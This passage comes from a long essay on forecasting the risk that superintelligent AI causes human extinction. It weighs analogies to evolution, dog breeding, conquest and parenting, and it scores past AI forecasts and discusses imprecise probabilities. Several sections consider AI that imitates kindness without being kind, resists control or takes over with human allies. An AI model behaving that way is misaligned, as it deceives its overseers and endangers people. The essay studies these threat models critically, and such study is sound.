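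Yudkowsky and Soares describe this difference themselves in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes. The AI model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much.

But they think the difference makes things worse. The genome has so little room that natural selection had to take shortcuts, and building people who really care about their friends was simpler than building people who could fake it whenever that helped them. A large network can hold an enormous number of separate patterns of friendly conversation, so it has less need to become friendly.

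*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* treats the same difference as a reason for optimism. No genome contains the concept of reproductive fitness, and humans took thousands of years to come up with it. A language model can define it on request, and can also represent ideas such as what promotes human welfare. The essay grants that understanding an idea doesn't make a model care about it, but argues that training can largely connect the two. A network has more room than a genome, but it could use that room to store either a detailed understanding of human welfare or a detailed guide to seeming nice, and people have to study trained networks to find out which they contain.

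A philosophy blogger who reviewed the book doubted that AI has urges, and asked which of its behaviours corresponds to liking sex. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied with a list that includes being polite, ending responses with a question, and telling people what they want to hear. All of these tend to go with good behaviour in training, but none would be a good thing for a powerful mind to want for its own sake.

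### What foresight changes

Human trainers can also plan ahead, as Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, using Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so natural selection couldn't penalise them for wanting it. AI developers can anticipate a temptation, include it in training and penalise the system for giving in. Moving the coin in a few training levels worked on the video-game program in much the same way.

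Harms accepts that this is an important difference and sees some hope in it, but he doubts whether trainers will foresee enough new situations. He imagines someone who becomes a digital copy of themselves and then edits the copy so that it only wants to do accounting. Deciding how to treat such a being would be a new kind of problem, and he thinks practically nothing in a language model's training prepares it for that, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms. He also doesn't see the leading companies trying to anticipate such cases.

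Yudkowsky and Soares add that trainers mostly don't know what they are selecting. Trainers can see that a network behaves well without knowing which internal structures make it do so, so Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to natural selection rather than to an engineer. Trainers knew even less about early models. Researchers can now detect some of a model's internal states, but nobody can yet determine a model's goals by examining its internals.

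Foresight therefore breaks the connection only in situations that trainers think of or that the training happens to cover. How much of a superintelligence's life would fall outside those situations is a question about AI that studying evolution won't answer.

### Is breeding a closer source?

If foresight matters this much, dogs may be a better analogy than wild animals. Breeders choose the animals' surroundings and which behaviour to reward, as AI trainers do for their models. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, about ten thousand years alongside humans have given dogs smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, as well as a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

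The essay also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares measure success in the wrong way. People judge dogs by whether they behave well around humans, which they mostly do, and not by whether they maximise their number of descendants in every possible environment.

One MIRI employee, giving a personal view, answered the comparison to dog breeding with the example of tigers. We can easily see a tiger's orange coat in a forest, but deer and antelope can't tell orange from green, so their eyesight never selected against the colour. Trainers may likewise miss some feature of an AI until it matters. Dog breeding has also had unwanted results, since breeders who wanted bulldogs and pugs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. And breeders always start from a dog, whose basic nature they know, whereas AI could vary in many more ways.

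A critic replied that trainers can also specify far more than breeders can, because they can give a network billions of examples of the output they want. Language models learned to write fluent English this way.

The breeding analogy is limited because, as its author points out, a superintelligent dog might love being looked after and replace us with better owners. Dogs are safe companions partly because they can't do this. So dogs are good evidence that people can shape how another mind behaves towards them, but they provide little evidence about what such a mind would do if it became more powerful than its breeders.

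### Yudkowsky's own standard

Yudkowsky has complained for years about people who argue that because AI is like some familiar thing, it will behave the way that thing does. He calls this argument by Greek analogy, after Socrates, who argued in Plato's *Phaedo* that waking comes from sleep, so the living must come from the dead and souls must exist in between.

He and Soares apply this standard to hopeful analogies, such as the proposal to train AI in simulated tribes of hunter-gatherers so that it develops human kindness. They reply that "optimization is not a magic ritual" in which a few familiar ingredients reproduce the whole human character. They doubt that even evolution would produce the same values if it restarted from around the jellyfish stage. They also warn against general comparisons between AI and living things, though they think some narrow ones are useful.

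By the same standard, the fact that evolution and gradient descent are both forms of optimisation isn't enough to support an analogy between them. In the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the character Simplicia asks why anyone would declare the whole problem intractable because of a comparison with evolution, instead of studying how AI works. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have departed from them. This doesn't refute the argument, which needs only a process that favours some behaviour and a creature that wants something else.

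A person can consistently use evolution to support a bad prediction about AI and reject it as support for a good one, because the two inferences need different amounts of similarity between evolution and AI training. The conclusion that an AI's aims will differ somehow from what training rewarded is much weaker than the conclusion that it will be kind in the way humans are, so it can hold despite more differences between the two processes. People go wrong when they draw more specific bad predictions from the analogy. If the details of evolution are too unlike AI training to predict kindness, they are also too unlike it to predict how far an AI's aims will stray, or whether the result will be deadly.

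*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* tries to show that the comparison between evolution and AI works in other areas. One of its examples is that attackers tend to win arms races against defenders, which fits what happened to KataGo. Such examples support the comparison a little, but matches collected after seeing the results are much weaker evidence than predictions made in advance.

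Harms points out that Yudkowsky and Soares also make the argument without evolution. Suppose you train an AI to paint your barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or it might instead like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm, or your look of approval. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the training can't distinguish between them. This argument is directly about AI, and it is the one people should test. The human case shows that a creature can come to want something other than what it was selected for, and that this can stay hidden until the creature has new options.

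Even the human case looks different if you pick another feature. Most people still want children, and there are more than eight billion of us, so a biologist from 10,000 BC might have called humans a great success at reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that reliable contraception is only a few generations old, that birth rates have since fallen in most of the world, and that a superintelligence would have far more options than we do. But then the argument depends on how those options would affect an AI's aims, which we can't learn from humans.

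### Humans and other animals

People who expect the worst often compare our future to that of animals whose world humans took over. The comparison has a great many cases to choose from:

| Animal | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | Numbers fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910 | Machines replaced most of their work |
| Wild primates | More than half of all species are endangered | People want timber and farmland |
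| Bees | People protect them | They pollinate crops |
| Dogs | Hundreds of millions live with people | People like them |

The figure for horses comes from *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares note that the surviving horses were either useful or loved. The figure for primates comes from a reader's reply to Transformer's *Book Review*, which criticizes the two for never explaining why humans keep monkeys around. The bee analogy comes from *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, which argues that a far stronger species can have good reasons to look after a weaker one.

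All four rows have a sound causal explanation, so each passes the first half of Bartha's test. But every explanation is about what people wanted and whether they could get it another way. To know which row applies to us, we would have to know what a superintelligence would want, which is what we were trying to learn from the analogy.

Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons for choosing the first two rows. They argue that we couldn't stay useful to a superintelligence as bees are to us, because it could turn our matter and energy into something that served it better. Their *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* also calls the human wish to preserve nature a quirk that an AI probably wouldn't share. These may be good arguments, but neither comes from the animal examples, which show only that either outcome is possible.

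### Conquest by a stronger people

Transformer quotes Yudkowsky and Soares comparing humanity's position to "the Aztecs facing down guns". They expect a superintelligence to attack with technology we didn't know was possible, as has usually happened when a more advanced group met a less advanced one.

But guns were only part of the reason for the Aztec defeat. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers. Tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule helped him win, and smallpox had killed a large part of the population before he did. Someone who focuses on the allies instead of the guns will worry more about an AI that recruits people than about unknown weapons, and might also conclude that a united humanity would be much harder to defeat.

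Weaker peoples have sometimes won, too. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, partly because the Ethiopians had bought modern rifles. This supports the hope that people could use other AI systems to defend themselves, but the Ethiopians had years to buy rifles and learn to use them, and we might not have that long.

The conquest analogy is therefore good evidence that a small force with surprising advantages can bring down a much larger society. We can't use it to tell whether a superintelligence would want to do so. The conquerors were humans who wanted gold, land and labour, and we know this from evidence other than their weapons.

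### Children and parents

A gentler comparison is that AI is humanity's child. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* reviews *Raising AI*, in which De Kai argues that we should think of AI as something to raise rather than defend ourselves against. Children often keep many of their parents' values, so a well-raised AI might keep ours.

Children don't get their values from upbringing alone, though. They are born with human brains, which are ready to form attachments and to care what others think, and they depend on adults for many years. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nearly all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young later look after their parents in only a few species. If good upbringing works only on a brain like ours, it won't work on an AI, which doesn't have one.

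AI inherits something from us because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, so it can also learn to imitate kindness without becoming kind. The analogy shows that a mind can imitate a trait without acquiring it, but not that this is what usually happens.

AI trainers have one advantage over parents because they choose what to reward, while parents can't switch off any reward a child's brain gives for bullying or cheating. But trainers lack the parents' main advantage of thousands of generations of experience with the same kind of child. Many well-raised children also reject their parents' values once they leave home, so even parenting doesn't support much confidence that taught values will last.

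### Companies and states

People already live alongside companies and states, which can do things that no individual can, such as building an airliner. *Understanding AI* uses the Second World War to argue that greater intelligence doesn't bring control. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing were cleverer than the Allied leaders they worked for, but neither gained much political power. Their ideas were useless without uranium plants and listening stations, which governments controlled.

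The analogy relies on clever people needing resources that others controlled. It would hold, at least at first, for an AI that also depended on people for its resources. But Fermi and Turing wanted the Allies to win, so we can't infer from their case how easily the leaders could have controlled scientists who didn't. An AI might also be able to make a million copies of itself, which neither man could do.

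The debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky published as a book opens with a comparison to toolmakers. Hanson notes that companies make tools that help improve other tools, and that these improvements can form a loop. No toolmaker has yet used such a loop to take over the world economy, which is a reason to doubt that a self-improving AI would. But in all those companies people did most of the inventing, and they left, sold their ideas or set up rival firms. An AI that did its own inventing might keep its discoveries to itself.

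People who expect trouble can use companies as well. The East India Company began as a group of London merchants and ended up ruling much of India with its own army. Its directors were ordinary people who wanted profit, and they caused enormous harm without any plan to destroy India. But the British government took over its territories in 1858, so the company can also illustrate a powerful agent losing to a stronger one. Unlike a superintelligence that ran its own machines, the company would always have needed people to act for it, and they could refuse orders, take bribes, write to Parliament or mutiny, as many of its Indian soldiers did in 1857.

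## What the record of AI forecasts shows

Using analogies and reference classes takes a lot of judgement, so people often ask who has forecast well before. Past success is a reason to trust someone's next forecast if that forecast takes the same skill. An engineer who correctly predicts the top speed of each new car has shown that she understands engines, but not that she can predict where their owners will drive.

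Some forecasts about AI concern capability, such as a score on a test or the date of a mathematical proof, and people have checked many of these against the results. Nobody can yet check forecasts about how minds more capable than ours would behave, because no such mind exists.

### Early forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh analysed five famous predictions, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field to a set of forecasts Kurzweil made in 1999. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and poor at judging when human-level AI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite that study and add that predictions tend to cluster around 25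 years ahead, whatever year they are made. Predictions that follow this pattern are little use for judging when human-level AI will arrive.

Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming", but we still can't say who was right.

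Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts partly because he had come across the view that people had repeatedly over-hyped AI. Simon's prediction fits that view, but some later ones don't. A 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers included 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what had happened six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

### The 2022 tournament

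The most careful attempt to forecast extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, they also rewarded persuasive explanations and accurate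 predictions of what other participants would say.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out.

Four months of argument hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits that explanation.

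More ordinary obstacles included slow replies and dropouts. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Very small estimates may also depend on how the question is worded. According to the same discussion, when the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect tournament participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter when the dispute is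 between 3% and 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This is a sensible way to make such a disagreement testable, although each side still has to decide how much an event in 2030 should count as evidence about a catastrophe decades later.

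### How the near-term questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of those questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
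| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But both overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

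The table is limited evidence for trusting the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%. Multiplying its ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four AI results were independent, but all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. Someone who was wrong about that would have been wrong four times, so the table is closer to one piece of evidence than to four. It is also evidence about who understood the pace of AI, and extinction depends on much else.

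Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute also found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risks, but with so few questions and such similar scores, it could easily have missed a modest one. The scores are therefore not evidence for or against the worried participants' views.

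### Forecasts that were too low

The same error had shown up in a smaller experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

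People can do better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a programming test (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

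Larger panels now collect forecasts regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the experts gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In June 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeated questions like this will show how people revise their forecasts as well as how accurate their first forecasts were.

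The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but were still too low. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

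In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but models reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have done it in September 2026, with OpenAI's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

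He traces part of his error to expecting test scores to rise by equal amounts in each period. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in one period. Someone who expects it to keep rising by two points per period would predict 12% after four more periods. If the score doubles each period instead, it reaches 64%. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

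Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high, and most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output so far. The errors on capability are also correlated, as they were in the tournament, because one fast trend can make dozens of forecasts too low at once. If the trend slowed, people who had learned to raise all their forecasts could find them all too high.

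### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Long arguments also contain forecasts, but someone has to extract them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, does so for the debate between the two men that began in 2008. "FOOM" was their word for an intelligence explosion that happens in one place within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this likely at some point, while Hanson expected growth to spread across many projects and companies. The retrospective selects incidental predictions that events had already tested and compares how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by the results.

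| Issue | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | Closer by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts | Almost no chance of leading to real intelligence | A promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI or digital copies of human brains | AI first | Copies slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky |
| AI systems sharing what they have learned | Very hard | Easier as designs became standard | Hanson |
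| Improvements to one project helping others | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Source of progress | Mainly better algorithms | Mainly computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

It concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though anyone who gives extra weight to Cyc could call it a draw. Two other issues were too open to interpretation to score. For example, AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a good design can do without human knowledge, but language models' reliance on an enormous amount of human writing fits Hanson's view.

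The verdict on computing power now looks less secure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His claim about algorithms partly supports Yudkowsky's position. But nobody has come close to showing that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's, as Yudkowsky estimated it probably could.

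Suppose each correct prediction doubles the odds that its author is the better guide. With three for Hanson and two for Yudkowsky, an undecided person would go from 50% to 67% confidence that Hanson is the better guide. If the point about computing power is a draw, that person stays at 50%. According to the retrospective, Hanson now puts the chance that AI dooms humanity below 1%, and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%. Their odds differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand, so five disputed predictions can't do much to settle their disagreement.

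The two predictions about sharing bear on part of the original dispute. If what one system learns, or an improvement to its design, spreads easily to others, a single project is less likely to leave everyone else far behind. But several AI systems with similar abilities could still have aims that are bad for us, and events have not tested any prediction either man made about aims.

One reader went further, suggesting that if people still can't agree whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, it may have been astrology all along. That seems too harsh for Cyc, where the outcome is clear, but it is a fair warning to anyone who boasts of a record without listing the predictions.

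### Why a good score can hide a bad estimate of a small risk

Forecasts of extinction are often small probabilities, and the usual ways of scoring hardly register errors in these. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better, and forecasters average them over many events. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, and logarithmic scores of 0.36 and 1.20. Under either rule, people do best on average by reporting what they believe.

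Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and almost zero, a difference of about 0.0001, even though the first probability was ten thousand times the second. Changing an ordinary forecast from 60% to 61%, for something that then happens, improves the Brier score by 0.0079, about 79 times that difference.

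Narayanan and Kapoor work this out for two forecasters. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. On average, G's score is worse by about 0.000025 on the logarithmic rule and 0.0000003 on the Brier rule.

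Luck affects their scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at roughly 0.1, so the average over N events typically varies by √(0.1/N). That variation shrinks to the size of the gap only when N reaches about a hundred million for the logarithmic score and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

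That conclusion is too strong. The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them and most of the luck cancels out, so about a hundred thousand events would be enough under either rule. No individual makes that many forecasts, but EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. (The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.)

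An even quicker test is to look only at the forecasts of 1%. As with clean runs of a safety test, if 300 unrelated events were each given a 1% chance and none happened, that would be good evidence that the true rate is lower than 1%.

But those 300 events would have to be things like bank failures or freak storms, and Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at predicting familiar events may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. In their example, someone with an excellent record on elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, and the record wouldn't persuade anyone to believe it.

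They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates of rare risks upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives an event no chance at all gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range. This only partly distorts the estimate, because someone torn between 1% and one in a million should take the arithmetic mean, as with rival reference classes. That mean is about 0.5%, which is within a factor of two of the higher figure.

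### From capability to behaviour

It may soon become easier to measure how well forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. Because an AI can answer thousands of varied questions, researchers could plot its accuracy against how unusual the questions are, though they still couldn't include any about how a superintelligence behaved.

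The recent errors on capability do give people a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. How much this should change an extinction forecast depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. In simplified form,

chance of extinction = chance that superhuman AI arrives × chance that it then kills everyone

Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying a 38% chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2100 by a 1% chance that it then kills everyone. If the recent record convinced her that superhuman AI was certain to arrive by then, her forecast would rise to 1%. To reach the AI experts' median of 3%, she would also have to triple the 1% chance that it kills everyone, and no test score would justify that. She might raise it because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but she would have to defend that argument about safety work separately.

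Forecasters who have predicted AI capabilities well also disagree about how AIs will behave. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which competing AIs become more power-seeking over several years. Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he scored. The leaders of AI companies have also been nearly right about the pace, but many of them expect the results to be very good for humanity.

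## Setting a probability when the evidence is thin

Forecasters with good records on AI's capabilities disagree about its behaviour, so anyone who wants a probability for what a superintelligence would do has to estimate it from thin evidence. A credence, or degree of belief, reflects the balance of a person's evidence for and against a claim, but not how much evidence they have.

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called weight. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". The philosopher James Joyce later contrasted weight with balance, the direction in which the evidence points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the difference with two coins. You have watched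 many tosses of one, and about half came up heads. You know nothing about the other, which may be biased. You might reasonably give heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin.

The two credences should respond very differently to new evidence. Freitas-Groff's formula for dangerous inventions, (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), also works for coins if n is the number of tosses and k the number of heads. Suppose the familiar coin has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and each coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The credence in heads rises from 50% to 50.5% (510.5/1,011) for the familiar coin and from 50% to 95% (10.5/11) for the unfamiliar one.

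A person who gives 50% to an untested claim about superintelligence has little evidence for that number, and should expect good evidence to move them a long way. If they can't think of anything that would move them more than a percentage point or two, they are treating a guess as if it were as well supported as a 50% estimate for a coin they had watched land a thousand times.

### Why "nobody knows" doesn't mean 50%

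Ignorance alone doesn't justify a probability of 50%, though people sometimes reason this way about whether a superintelligence would kill us. The reasoning is tempting with a coin, whose two sides look alike, but less so in an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody knows whether the next object will be toothpaste, but there is no more reason to put the chance at 50% than at 30% or 70%.

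Giving every possibility an equal probability also makes the result depend on how you list them. If you list only "it kills us" and "it doesn't", the probability that a superintelligence kills us is 50%. If you list "it kills us", "it ignores us" and "it helps us", that probability falls to a third, with no new evidence.

It is also inconsistent to give a 50% chance to every claim you have no evidence about. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* imagines an alien coin with unfamiliar dimensions. Suppose you give one side a 50% chance on the first toss, and would raise this to 51% for the second toss if that side came up. You must then give two in a row a chance of 0.5 × 0.51, or 25.5%, so you think it unlikely without having any evidence against it. Similarly, someone who gives 50% to "a superintelligence would be hostile" and also 50% to "a superintelligence would be hostile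 and would defeat us" is committed to thinking that a hostile one would certainly defeat us.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think a person may hold a range of credences instead of a single one. They compare the person to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion that fits the evidence. The members all say roughly 50% for the familiar coin, but their answers for the unfamiliar one range from 0% to 100%, so the person suspends judgement about it. Suspending judgement is harder for someone with a single credence, because they must think at least one side of any bet is worth taking or breaks even.

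The main objection is that a very wide range never narrows. Suppose you find evidence that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Each committee member should then multiply the odds they give the claim by ten. The table shows the results after one such piece of evidence and after three independent ones.

| Starting credence | After one piece | After three pieces |
|---|---|---|
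| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A person who starts with a range of 10% to 90% ends up almost sure, but someone who starts with 0% to 100% keeps that whole range, because no such evidence can change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Excluding those two values hardly helps, because the range still includes probabilities so close to 0% that three pieces of evidence, or even three hundred, would leave them near it.

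The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result. He thought complete ignorance was a rather trivial state, and that nobody should expect a model of it to be much use in practice. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that the full range is never the right one. But *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects that the evidence doesn't settle whether a narrower range should stop at 1% or at 0.001%. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that belief inertia is widespread for people who want their ranges to reflect only their evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of ranges avoids it.

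It is more sensible to start from a wide range of probabilities that stops short of 0 and 1 than from the full range, since people do learn from watching things they don't understand. The full range is a fair model of the participant in the 1998 debate who said that nobody can put a probability on anything a superintelligence might do. On this model, he could watch a superintelligence for a century and still have no opinion about its next action.

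Ranges can also make it harder to act. Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5. But if someone's probability for heads is a range from 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet could be anywhere from −10 to 15, so they may feel free to refuse each in turn and miss the certain gain. Other philosophers have since found decision rules that forbid refusing both, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say these rules give odd advice in other cases.

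### Should governments use such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the ranges as well as the single numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, but they think extinction by AI has no usable reference class. The second is to deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts because they have seen thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls as size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the laws governing it will develop.

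That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, where estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more, one of the reasons participants discussed was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Their argument about policy is roughly this:

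1. A government should restrict people's freedom only for reasons it can justify to reasonable people who disagree.
2. It can't justify a probability to them in this way without data or a trusted theory.
3. Nobody has either for extinction by AI.
4. So governments shouldn't restrict AI development because of such probabilities.

They have no objection to such forecasts as an academic activity, and accept that companies may find them useful.

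A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, but readers will disagree about what the word means. Numbers also let people compare how much an event would change their estimates. In the product manager's example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. The second sees an 80% chance of the attack and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

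The example also shows that numbers can reveal an inconsistency that repeating "very unlikely" could hide. The first person gave a 1% chance of the attack, then a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it happened. Multiplied together, these make one in 100,000, which is already ten times the total this person started with.

Giving numbers also makes forecasters accountable, at least on questions that get resolved. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, and the invasion began on February 24. Anyone can now compare these forecasts with what newspapers were predicting. Nobody will be able to check forecasts of extinction this way, so forecasters have to be held accountable on earlier events, such as the cyberattack. Putting a number on a belief makes it clear enough to criticise but gives no reason to hold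 it.

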